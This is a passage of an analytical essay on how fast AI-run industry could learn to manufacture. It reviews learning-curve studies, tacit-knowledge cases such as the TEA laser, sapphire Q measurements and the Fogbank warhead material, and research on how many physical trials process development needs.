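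Knowledge also moves between companies. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20%. A company learned three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) likewise found that makers of another type of memory chip learned from one another, but mostly from their own production.

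A company can still learn a great deal from its rivals because there are so many of them. If it has made 10 million of the industry's 100 million chips, it learns as much from the other 90 million as from 30 million of its own. Its effective experience is then 40 million chips, three quarters of it from rivals. If all the companies pooled their knowledge completely, that would rise to 100 million, and at a 20% learning rate the company's costs would fall by about a quarter.

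Such figures may be somewhat too high. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds less learning in the memory-chip industry once it accounts for each company making several kinds of chip at once. It also finds that companies learn most when a product is new.

### Applying the curves to AI-run factories

All these studies describe human organisations, and some of what slowed them would not affect AI. A company that ran its factories with copies of the same AI would not lose knowledge when workers left, and could give every factory the full records of all the others. The second shift at the car plant suggests that such sharing could work well even for physical production, at least where the new factory had the same tools and layout.

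Part of the measured learning may not apply to machines. Benkard notes that in labour-intensive industries such as aircraft and shipbuilding, people mainly get faster by repeating a task. A robot with good control software might work at full speed on its first day, and copies would start with the same skill. In chipmaking and chemicals, learning consists mostly of small adjustments to the process. AI could choose those adjustments better, but it would still need to know how the process behaves.

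A bigger limitation is that learning curves measure experience by the number of units produced, although engineers learn from experiments. Consider a new chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a week and takes 12 weeks to process each one. It will have started 12,000 wafers before the first one is finished. With a 20% learning rate, Wright's law would predict that the cost per wafer had fallen by 95% before anyone had tested a finished chip. Engineers would have learned something from inspecting unfinished wafers, but not nearly enough to cut costs by that much.

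For the same reason, a learning curve does not show that AI could quickly make a product cheap just by building a huge number of factories. The companies behind these curves made their units over months or years and could correct mistakes along the way. An AI that made the same number all at once would repeat each mistake in every unit.

AI would not necessarily have to make as many units as people did to learn the same lessons. Ford built 400 armoured cars a month because the army wanted them, and its engineers might have learned just as much from 40. If a fault appears in the 20th unit and nobody finds the cause until the 500th, the curve shows an improvement only after 500 units. A better analyst might have fixed the fault by the 21st, but the curve doesn't show how few units were needed. Some lessons would still take many units, since a fault that affects one unit in 10,000 may not appear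 in the first thousand.

People also use learning curves for products that nobody has made in quantity. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies Wright's law to parts of fusion power plants, such as magnets and standardised buildings, and treats learning as a source of uncertainty in its cost estimates. This uncertainty is considerable, since after ten doublings of output a learning rate of 10% leaves cost at 35% of its original level and a rate of 20% leaves it at 11%. Forecasts of how fast robots will get cheaper have the same weakness. They are also harder to make because AI might design and make the robots, rather than the kind of organisation that produced the historical rates.

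## Know-how that workers have but have not written down

Some of what people learn in a factory ends up in its tools and procedures, as at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, and some stays with the workers, as it apparently did at Lockheed. An AI could read the procedures in a company's files, but it would have to learn the workers' know-how from them or work it out again.

### Polanyi's idea and Collins's distinctions

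The term tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher and argued that people know more than they can tell. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, which brings the bicycle upright. Most cyclists could not state this rule, and memorising it is not enough to teach someone to ride.

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying how scientists pass on such skills. Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, quotes his complaint that Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is". In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

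Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe with some effort but haven't, because they keep it secret, nobody has asked, or they assume everyone knows it. For example, an operator may always let a tub of glue warm up before using it and never think to mention it.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as feeling that a screw has gone in crooked. Workers can't explain how they do it, but a machine may not need the explanation. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect crooked screws by measuring the twisting force.

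Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by taking part in the group's activities. The rules of a language are the usual example. In a factory, it might include a shared sense of how bad a scratch has to be before someone stops the line. No single worker sets this threshold, and it can shift without anyone announcing a change.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

Collins's first study was of the TEA laser, a powerful type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to.

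Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Laboratories learned by visiting or phoning a laboratory that already had one, or by exchanging staff with it. Collins traced 12 main transfers of information, four of which involved people moving for a longer period. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

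Some of the missing knowledge was secret because the laboratories were competing. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. One told Collins that he gave "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that its published articles proved it had built the laser but never contained enough for others to copy it.

In other cases, the experts did not know what mattered. One laboratory's laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that people thought was insignificant at the time, so a visitor could have examined every part of the laser without learning why it worked.

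The experts could also be wrong about what was difficult. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

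Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument, because the field was new and the skill was visible in the apparatus. He also thought a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Much of the knowledge could also be written down once someone understood it. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, although the first laboratory to follow it still phoned its authors to check the tolerances.

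The TEA laser is good evidence that technical papers leave out things a builder needs. It is much weaker evidence that those things could never be put into words, or that a very good physicist could not have worked them out. Someone who calculated how the electrode shape affected the electric field might have realised that a banister rail would work as an electrode.

### Measuring the quality of sapphire

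Collins's later case concerns a measurement that Western scientists could not repeat for about 20 years. Physicists wanted mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors made from a material that keeps vibrating for a long time after it is struck. They express this as a quality factor, *Q*. If *f* is the frequency of the vibration and *τ* is the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size, then

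*Q* = π × *f* × *τ*

A group at Moscow State University reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million before the summer of 1999. At 40,000 vibrations a second, typical of these crystals, the Russian figure gives a *τ* of about 53 minutes, compared with less than seven for the best Western figure.

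The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it vibrating and watches the vibration die away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the result too low. Much of the skill is in preventing these leaks.

Physicists from the University of Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high value on either visit. The Glasgow group spent another three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a piece of sapphire the Russian had left behind, and reached only about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another piece, and after a week's work they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian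 present.

Some of what the Glasgow group learned was easy to describe. The Russian used a much shorter thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also made most of his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours the Glasgow group had spent pumping out air before each run.

Other lessons were harder to put into words. The thread needed a thin film of grease where it touched the crystal. Too little made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. The Russian sometimes greased the thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied this and found that only some of them had suitable skin. They judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left.

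They also learned how long to keep trying. They had tended to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning, while their visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. Collins suggests that scientific papers should report how many attempts a measurement took, which would give readers some of this information without a visit.

An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had reached a similar result independently, so it was possible to succeed without personal contact. But the visits gave the Glasgow group a reason to continue, because after watching the Russians work they trusted a result they had never seen for themselves.

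Collins used the case to distinguish five things that people can learn from a visit but not from a paper. They overlap with his later three kinds, and they are more useful for asking what an AI could learn:

| Collins's term | Why a paper does not convey it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who volunteered nothing |
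| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't think to ask | Using a very short thread |
| Ostensive knowledge | Someone has to show it, because words and pictures are not enough | The right amount of grease |
| Unrecognised knowledge | The expert does something important without realising that it matters | The transformer in one TEA laser |
| Uncognizable knowledge | People can do it but don't know how | Speaking one's native language |

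Collins found no sign that uncognizable knowledge passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, since both were already trained physicists. Most of what held the Glasgow group back was therefore knowledge that people could show one another or eventually explain.

### Fogbank

Nuclear weapons designers have faced the same problem for longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses historical records and designers' recollections to argue that some of the necessary knowledge exists only in people. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, it argues, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become "uninvented", and redeveloping them would be partly like inventing them again.

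It would be only partly like that, because people would still know that such weapons are possible. A physicist who had helped to build another kind of laser told Collins it took so much patience to start that nobody would have believed in it without knowing it could work.

The United States had to relearn part of this work when it refurbished an old warhead. One component was a classified material code-named Fogbank, which the country had last made in the 1980s. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the staff who knew how to run it had retired or left. Most of the old production facilities were gone too.

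NNSA saw the danger in 2000 and planned to build a new facility early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in a surviving pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the new facility opened about a year late, work at the pilot plant stopped for a time when the money went to other programmes, and NNSA put off the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007, it found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late.

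*Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, from the defence news site TWZ, draws on a Los Alamos National Laboratory article to report that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their product was purer than the original. This was a problem because the warhead needed the impurity. Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, adds that the new team used cleaning methods that had not existed in the 1980s, and that it took months to find the problem.

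The original makers had not known about the impurity's role either. Their cleaning method happened to leave some of it behind, and a later step relied on its effect, but nobody had documented, tested or controlled it. They had seen similar production failures but had not traced them to the impurity. Once the new team understood its role, they kept removing the impurity but added the right amount back in a separate step and monitored it.

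The most important fact in the Fogbank case was one that nobody had ever known, though the story is often told as one of lost know-how. A retired worker could not have revealed it in an interview, but might still have solved the problem by insisting on the old cleaning method, which is how people pass on knowledge they do not know they have.

In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies that it forgot how to make the material. It says it never lost the recipe, but concedes that the departure of experienced staff made production harder to rebuild. The denial and the claim that NNSA forgot may both be right, since a team can have the recipe and still be unable to make the product.

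The effect of the lost knowledge is easy to exaggerate. NNSA spent $69 million more than planned, but only $22 million of that went on solving the production problems. The rest paid for the substitute material and for keeping an idle assembly plant ready. The GAO also notes that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long as the opening of the new facility. Relearning the process may therefore have taken about as long as NNSA had originally allowed.

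Los Alamos still takes the risk of losing know-how seriously. It devoted an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares what its weapons staff know (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

### How firms move know-how

Companies that open new factories face the same difficulty. Intel's "copy exactly" policy dealt with it by requiring engineers to copy the machines and anything else that might affect the process, even if nobody had shown that it mattered. The only exceptions were when copying was impossible or a change had overwhelming advantages. Engineers then compared measurements from the new factory with those from the factory that had developed the process, and looked for the cause of any mismatch. Staff from the new factory also trained at the original one.

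Exact copying can transfer know-how that nobody has recognised. A new Fogbank plant that copied the old cleaning step exactly would have kept the impurity. But engineers also copy things that don't matter. A laser builder following the same rule would have gone on trying to make precise electrodes when a banister rail would have worked. Exact copying also requires a working original, and the old Fogbank facility no longer existed.

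TSMC moved both people and a proven process when it built its first advanced factory in Arizona. The factory's N4 process was a refined version of N5, which had been in production in Taiwan since 2020. TSMC trained hundreds of American engineers in Taiwan, many of them for a year or more. In July 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying Arizona had too few skilled workers to install the machines. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help.

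TSMC reported good yields once the factory was running, though it did not publish the underlying figures. In October 2024, the head of its American business said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. In January 2025, chief executive C.C. Wei told investors that volume production had begun in the previous quarter, with yields comparable to Taiwan's. These claims suggest that a company can move even a very difficult process to a new workforce with little loss of yield, as long as it already has people who can run it.

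Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, had no such factory to copy. Two former Tesla executives founded it in 2016, and it bought much of its machinery from China. Its first large factory, in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, had a planned capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, but in 2023 it made less than 1% of that. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

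Battery production depends on many small adjustments, such as those that make a machine coat and dry a thin film evenly, and a company that buys the machine does not automatically get those settings. But Northvolt also had other problems, because it was planning factories in several countries and trying to make some of its own battery materials before its first factory worked properly. It had also hired engineers from Asian battery makers, so it had some experience. Its failure shows that money and machines are not enough, but it does not show how much of the trouble came from missing know-how.

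### What an AI could learn from workers

Damon Binder, who has written a series of essays on how fast AI could expand physical production, argued in 2026 that tacit knowledge would not be a special obstacle for AGI. Office work also depends on it: a new employee has to learn whose approval really matters, which figures in a spreadsheet are unreliable and what a particular customer means by "urgent". An AI that can do nearly all remote work must therefore be good at picking up unwritten knowledge. Once one copy has learned a skill, its developers can give it to as many other copies as they need. Binder also suspects that existing text and video contain more of this know-how than people assume.

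Language supports Binder's argument. Collins himself used it as an example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Yet language models learned to write fluently from an enormous number of examples, without being given a complete set of rules. If know-how is tacit only because people can't put it into words, an AI may still be able to learn it.

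Copying an AI could save a great deal of learning time. If a job takes 1,000 hours to learn and a company needs 500 people to do it, those people will spend half a million hours learning in total. An AI would need to learn the job only once. Each copy would still have to adjust to its own machine, because two machines of the same model can behave slightly differently, but that should take far less time than learning the job.

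But Binder's argument is about the ability to learn, and an AI also needs data to learn from. Language models were trained on much of the internet, but no comparable record exists of how hard an experienced worker presses on a seal or what a pump sounds like the day before it fails. Forethought cites the expense of collecting such data as one reason to expect AI to automate physical work later than office work.

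Forethought also proposes collecting this know-how by having workers wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI could then watch what they do, give them advice and look for improvements to the whole process. This would need no new robots, and the workers would be more productive while the AI learned from them.

Recording many workers at once would also help with rare problems. Suppose 500 workers do the same job, and a certain fault occurs once in every 2,000 hours of work. One worker would see it about once a year. If all 500 wore cameras for one 160-hour month, the AI would have 80,000 hours of recordings, including about 40 examples of the fault and how different workers responded.

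Cameras and microphones would capture some of Collins's five kinds of knowledge better than others. An AI that watched the sapphire experiment would have noticed the short thread at once. It could also have learned to judge the grease, because the physicists did this by eye and could check their judgement against a number from each run. It might even have measured the film's thickness instead.

Touch is harder to record. A video of someone pushing a connector into place behind a panel shows the arm but not the small click they feel in their fingertips. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, with some 17,000 sensors in the skin of the hand, and that current ways of training robots don't try to reproduce it. By Binder's count, about a third of the tasks needed to run heavy industry involve movement and manual dexterity, and he expects automation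 to lag longest in work that people do by feel where they can't see.

Robots can get around some of this. In 2025, Benjie Holson, who had worked on robots at Google for eight years, published a set of handling tasks that he thought robots could not yet do. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder set that no robot has completed. People usually train such robots by remotely operating them through a task many times. This records the robot's own movements, so the AI doesn't have to infer them from video of a human hand.

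A factory's owners can also change the job. Workers still assemble most bundles of electrical wiring by hand, because loose cables are difficult for machines to handle. A designer who can't teach a robot to do this may be able to use rigid connectors, or arrange the parts so that the robot can see and reach every joint. The AI would then not need the workers' skill, but the new design would need its own trials.

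Workers might not want to cooperate. If they expect the recordings to help replace them, they have more reason to withhold what they know than the laser scientists did, who were only protecting their research. They could follow the official procedure while the camera is on and save their shortcuts for later. They could refuse to wear the devices, or their union could demand a share of the gains. Forethought accepts that the speed of adoption would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. An employer could pay workers for useful recordings, but might not know which tricks they had left out.

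Even willing workers and excellent sensors can miss something the product depends on. If Fogbank's original makers had worn cameras, a later team could have copied their cleaning method from the recordings, but would not have learned about the impurity, because nobody was measuring it. An AI could reduce this risk by keeping samples from every batch and measuring far more than people currently think necessary. If a new factory's product turned out worse than the old one's, the AI could then search the samples and measurements for differences.

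All these methods work best for products that people already make well, because a completely new process has no experienced workers to record. If an established battery maker let an AI record the work at one of its factories, the methods could help the AI open a second factory much faster than Northvolt tried to open its first.

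## How many physical trials a better designer would still need

Engineers at the first factory for a new process have to learn mostly from their own trials. The time this takes depends mainly on how many learning cycles must run in sequence and how long each one lasts.

### Counting cycles

The time from starting to build a new line to running it at full volume is roughly

total time = *N* × *L* + *F*

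Here *N* is the number of successive learning cycles, *L* is the length of each, and *F* is the construction and qualification time that does not overlap with the learning. Qualification means showing that a machine works properly before it handles products for sale.

A wafer spends about four months in a leading factory. If a new chip process needed ten cycles of that length, plus eight months of construction and qualification, it would take 48 months.

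*N* depends on how much engineers learn from each cycle. Suppose the process starts with 1,000 faults and engineers remove half of the remaining ones in each cycle. After ten cycles, about one fault is left. Reaching that point would take five cycles if they removed 75% each time, two if they removed 97%, and one if they removed 99.9%. The first improvements in diagnosis therefore save the most time. At four months per cycle, going from 50% to 75% saves 20 months, while going from 97% to 99.9% saves only four. Real faults won't follow this arithmetic exactly, because some hide others and repairs can cause new ones.

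A better designer could also shorten the cycles. The table starts from the 48-month example and adds one improvement at a time:

| Improvement | Months of learning | Construction and qualification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Five cycles are enough instead of ten | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Short loops of 12 days replace three of the five | 9.2 | 8 | 17.2 |
| The three short loops run at the same time | 8.4 | 8 | 16.4 |
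| Experimental wafers skip the queues, which halves every cycle | 4.2 | 8 | 12.2 |

The total time falls by three quarters. Two full passes remain, one to find what the short loops missed and one to confirm the repairs. Construction and qualification now take up about two thirds of the total, up from a sixth, so a designer who needed no trials would save only another four months.

### Saving trials and saving time

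Running the short loops in parallel saves little time in the table because they are already short, but running full-length cycles in parallel can save more than a year. Suppose a film peels off above a certain temperature, and engineers want to know which of 64 narrow temperature bands contains the limit. If they test one temperature per four-month cycle and halve the range after each result, they need six trials and 24 months. If they test seven temperatures at once, they can divide the range into eight parts, then divide the right part into eight again in a second cycle, which takes 14 trials but only eight months. Testing all 63 boundaries at once takes four months.

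So a designer with plenty of wafers and little time should run more trials. This matters when judging claims about efficient AI experiments, because most of them measure efficiency in trials rather than months.

Engineers can also learn more from each wafer. Suppose they want to test changes to three settings. If they make four wafers with the standard recipe and four with each change, they need 16. A factorial experiment needs only eight, one for each combination of old and new values. Each setting has its old value on four wafers and its new value on the other four, so the eight wafers measure every effect as precisely as the 16 would. They also reveal interactions, such as extra gas that helps only at a higher temperature.

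If each setting is tested at two values, the number of combinations doubles with each added setting and exceeds a million with 20 settings. Engineers therefore test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, which works only if most interactions between settings are small enough to ignore.

Bayesian optimisation chooses experiments one after another. An algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts how well each untried recipe will work, with a margin of uncertainty. The algorithm picks a recipe that looks good or whose result could improve the model a lot, then updates the model with the result. A self-driving laboratory combines this kind of algorithm with robots that carry out the experiments.

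*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of these laboratories. In the median study, the lab reached its target with a sixth as many experiments as a reference method, and the reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. But the reference method was usually random sampling, which a competent engineer would not use. Many of the comparisons also used old data or a computer model instead of new experiments.

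A laboratory making light-emitting nanocrystals ran 150 experiments spread evenly over nine settings, and its algorithm then beat the best of them in four rounds. The review divides 150 by four and lists this as a 37.5-fold acceleration, one of the most impressive results. But the algorithm had learned from those 150 experiments, so the laboratory could not have skipped them.

Few studies compare algorithms with people, and the gains in those studies are smaller. In a simple search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. In another test, 50 expert chemists competed with an algorithm to improve a reaction with ten adjustable settings. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The algorithm had overtaken them by the 15th experiment, and within 50 experiments it had found the best recipe, which none of the chemists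 found.

Adesiji and colleagues found that the algorithms' advantage over the reference method peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 40 to 80 for a step with four settings. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes a case of about this size, in which an algorithm optimised the temperature, power and two gas flows used to grow a crystalline film. From its results, the researchers worked out a rule simple enough for a person to follow by hand. A person who followed it without any algorithm, adjusting one setting after another, still needed 58 real runs to make a film nearly as good as the algorithm's best.

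### How many wafers it takes to see a small gain

In real factories, two wafers made with the same recipe can have quite different yields, and this noise can hide the effect of a change. Many of these tests leave out such noise.

Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, measured how serious the problem was. He obtained the yield of every wafer in selected production batches from five chip factories, two of them at several points in time. He used these figures to simulate thousands of split-lot experiments, in which 12 wafers get a new recipe and 12 get the old one. The simulated engineers adopted whichever recipe gave the higher average yield. They would choose the wrong recipe half the time if the experiment provided no information.

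| True improvement in yield | Chance of missing it, best case | Chance of missing it, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 3% | 18.5% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

After a product's first year, most improvements were worth only 0.5% to 3%, so a typical experiment was not much better than a coin toss at showing whether a change helped. Workers also made mistakes running the experiments, and one person at a factory told Bohn that they might process as many as a third of special batches incorrectly.

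The usual remedy is to use more wafers. If engineers adopt the recipe with the higher average and want a 90% chance of choosing correctly, the number of wafers they need for each recipe is about

*n* = 2 × (1.28 × *σ* / *δ*)²

Here *σ* is the typical variation between wafers, *δ* is the size of the improvement, and 1.28 is the normal-distribution value for the 90% chance. If *σ* is 20% and *δ* is 1%, they need about 1,300 wafers for each recipe, or 2,600 in all. For a 3% improvement, 290 in all would be enough. If they also want no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, they need more than six times as many.

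Bohn's own estimates are somewhat higher, probably because wafers get lost and some batches are noisier than others. For the two cases with noise of about 20%, he calculated that detecting a 1% improvement would take 148 batches in one and 184 in the other. Across all the factories, the number ranged from about 40 to 630.

A factory that starts 20 batches of a product a week would need more than seven weeks to start 148. If Tom's Hardware's estimate is right, TSMC should now be starting about 3,000 N2 wafers a day, so it could start a 148-batch experiment in little more than a day. Noise on modern lines may be quite different from what Bohn measured, but a large manufacturer can still overcome it by using more wafers, without adding many cycles. An AI with only a small pilot line could not do this, however well it analysed the results.

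A better designer could try to reduce the noise instead. Noise tends to be worst early in a ramp, when engineers have most to learn, and Bohn suggests they should sometimes reduce it before trying to raise the average yield. Robots that followed every instruction exactly would stop a third of the special batches from going wrong.

Another remedy is to measure the cause of a loss directly. In the polishing example, a longer polish might raise final yield by only 1%, which is hard to detect when yield varies by 20%. If inspectors count the leftover slivers of metal instead, the effect on that count may be as large as the variation between wafers, and then four wafers per recipe are enough. The engineers also get the answer the same day.

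*Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The algorithm uses measurements made between the stages of an experiment to decide how to continue, whereas the standard method uses only the final result. But someone has to know which quantity to measure, and Fogbank's makers did not.

### Engineers against algorithms

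*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between Bayesian optimisation and engineers at Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines for chip factories. Each contestant had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They used a simulator that the company had calibrated with real data, because real wafers would have been expensive and too variable for a fair comparison.

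Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target. Six engineers with doctorates took part, three senior ones with more than seven years of experience and three junior ones with less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them met the target for $105,000.

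The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching and did badly. Three algorithms made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers let one unsuccessful attempt continue, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

The algorithms did much better when they took over from the expert engineer partway through. The engineer made rough progress and narrowed the range of settings to search, which made a random recipe 90 times as likely to work. The best algorithm then did the fine-tuning, where even senior engineers struggled to meet all the requirements at once. With the best-timed handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. An earlier handover left the algorithm with too little information, while a later one meant the engineer had already spent money on poor choices.

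These costs measure trials better than they measure time. The engineers tried four recipes per batch on average, for $5,000, while the algorithm tried one, for $2,000. If the expert used batches of average size, $105,000 paid for 21 batches. If the engineer and the algorithm each spent half of the $52,000, they ran about five and 13 batches respectively. Together they would have halved the cost but only reduced the number of batches from 21 to 18. This hardly matters for a single etch, which is quick to repeat, but it would matter a lot if each batch took four months.

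The 2023 algorithms lacked the engineers' knowledge of plasma physics and could not use the pictures of the etched holes that the engineers saw. Language models have since overcome much of that disadvantage. In *VPEvolve* (2026), researchers gave a language model process manuals and tools for examining a chip's layout, and had it write recipes for correcting lithography masks so that the shapes print accurately. The model could test its recipes in commercial software only ten times per case. On both layers tested, its largest printing error was smaller than that of any of seven other methods.

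An AI can now carry out both parts of the strategy that won Lam's contest, and a superintelligence would presumably know far more than the company's best engineer, so it could cut the cost by more than half. But the contest covered one etch on a simulator, and *VPEvolve* also uses software to evaluate its results. Neither measured how many real wafers these methods would save in a process with thousands of steps.

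### Learning before production

Firms can do some of their learning before they build the factory. Pisano (1996), in *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology*, compared two ways of making drugs to see when this works. Traditional drugs come from chemical reactions that scientists understand well. The newer biotechnology drugs came from living cells, and making them often depended more on practical skill than on scientific understanding.

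In the chemical projects, firms that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments developed their processes faster. In the biotechnology projects, more laboratory work did not seem to save time. The firms chose their own approaches, so other differences between them may have mattered, but the contrast makes sense. A reaction vessel made ten times wider and taller has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface, so it is harder to cool. A chemist can calculate this and plan for it. Cells in a large tank may respond to the different stirring and oxygen supply by making a slightly different protein, which is hard to predict from experiments in a small flask.

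Pisano's comparison is good evidence that deeper theory can replace some of the learning in the factory. If AI let biologists understand cells as well as chemists understand simple reactions, drug makers could move much more of their work into the laboratory. Theory let the chemical firms replace large, slow trials with small, quick ones, but they still ran physical experiments.

Even good laboratory work can lose some of its value when a process moves to a factory. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some of what chip makers learn while developing a process applies only to the place where they developed it. A designer could reduce this loss by developing the process on the machines that will later make the product, which is the aim of Intel's "copy exactly" policy.

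Simulation moves learning even earlier, and AI has made some simulations much faster. In November 2026, a Samsung researcher described using AI and graphics processors to predict how heat spreads through a chip and where the chip warps. *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"* (박, 2026) reports that a calculation that used to take about a day now takes a minute or less, making it 1,000 to 4,000 times faster. *Samsung speeds up chip simulation in collaboration with NVIDIA* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives NVIDIA's figure of roughly 1,600 times for one case.

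If engineers ran that calculation once before each four-month pass, they would save one day in about 121. They would gain much more by using it to compare a thousand designs and discard those that would fail. Fast simulation therefore helps mainly by reducing *N*, and only to the extent that it predicts the real failures.

The memory chipmaker SK hynix has an AI model that predicts the shape an etch will leave, intended to reduce the number of real chips it builds during development. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*, reports that the model gives results similar to the company's conventional simulation, but faster. The model probably also shares that simulation's errors.

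Kim Jung-hwan, who leads the SK hynix team, gave two reasons why such models are hard to make accurate. The first, much like John Kibarian's, is that SK hynix brings in new machines and materials every year, before engineers can refine a model. The second is that engineers have few experimental results and many conditions to consider. A real etch has five or more stages, and five stages with only ten options each allow 100,000 combinations. Kim's answer is to train a model on a little data and use it to generate more. This fills the gaps between known results, but it cannot reveal a reaction that is missing from both the data and the model's physics.

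Vendors make similar claims for whole sequences of steps. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* says simulation can find recurring faults in memory chips "with less wafer experimentation". Engineers first have to process some real wafers and calibrate the simulation to match them.

Researchers are also testing whether language models can investigate an unfamiliar process. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) tests whether agents can work out the rules of a simulated reactor with invented chemicals, so they cannot look up the answer. They see only the pressure and small changes in mass, just as scientists have a limited view inside a real reactor. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026), agents choose the conditions for growing a film roughly one atomic layer at a time. The researchers control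 how good the feedback is and how far the chemistry departs from the ideal.

This is a sensible way to test scientific reasoning, and much closer to a process engineer's job than an exam is. But a simulated reactor only follows the rules its programmers wrote, so it can test whether an AI finds those rules but not whether the AI would notice a contaminated gas line that nobody thought to include.

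### AI in laboratories and factories in 2026

Lam Research sells simulators, but it also plans to run more physical experiments. Its laboratories already support more than a million experiments a year, about 2,700 a day. Evertiq's *Lam Research to invest more than $3 billion* (2026) reports that the company will spend that sum over five years and expects to raise its capacity for experiments by more than 50%. These plans suggest that simulation is not about to replace physical trials, because companies that sell simulators should be among the first to stop paying for experiments if it were.

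Lam also reports that it made process development up to 2.5 times faster in recent projects with customers, with teams in the United States, Asia and Europe working in parallel around the clock. According to I-Connect007, Lam's specialised facilities can often do weeks of experimental work in a few days. These are a supplier's best cases, and Lam does not separate the effect of AI from that of better equipment and organisation. But they suggest that trials can become much faster, and much of the gain seems to come from having more laboratories.

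AI analysis may even increase the number of trials, because learning more from each experiment makes it more worth running. Lam's customers are also attempting harder processes each year. Lam's spending therefore does not prove that any single process needs as many trials as before.

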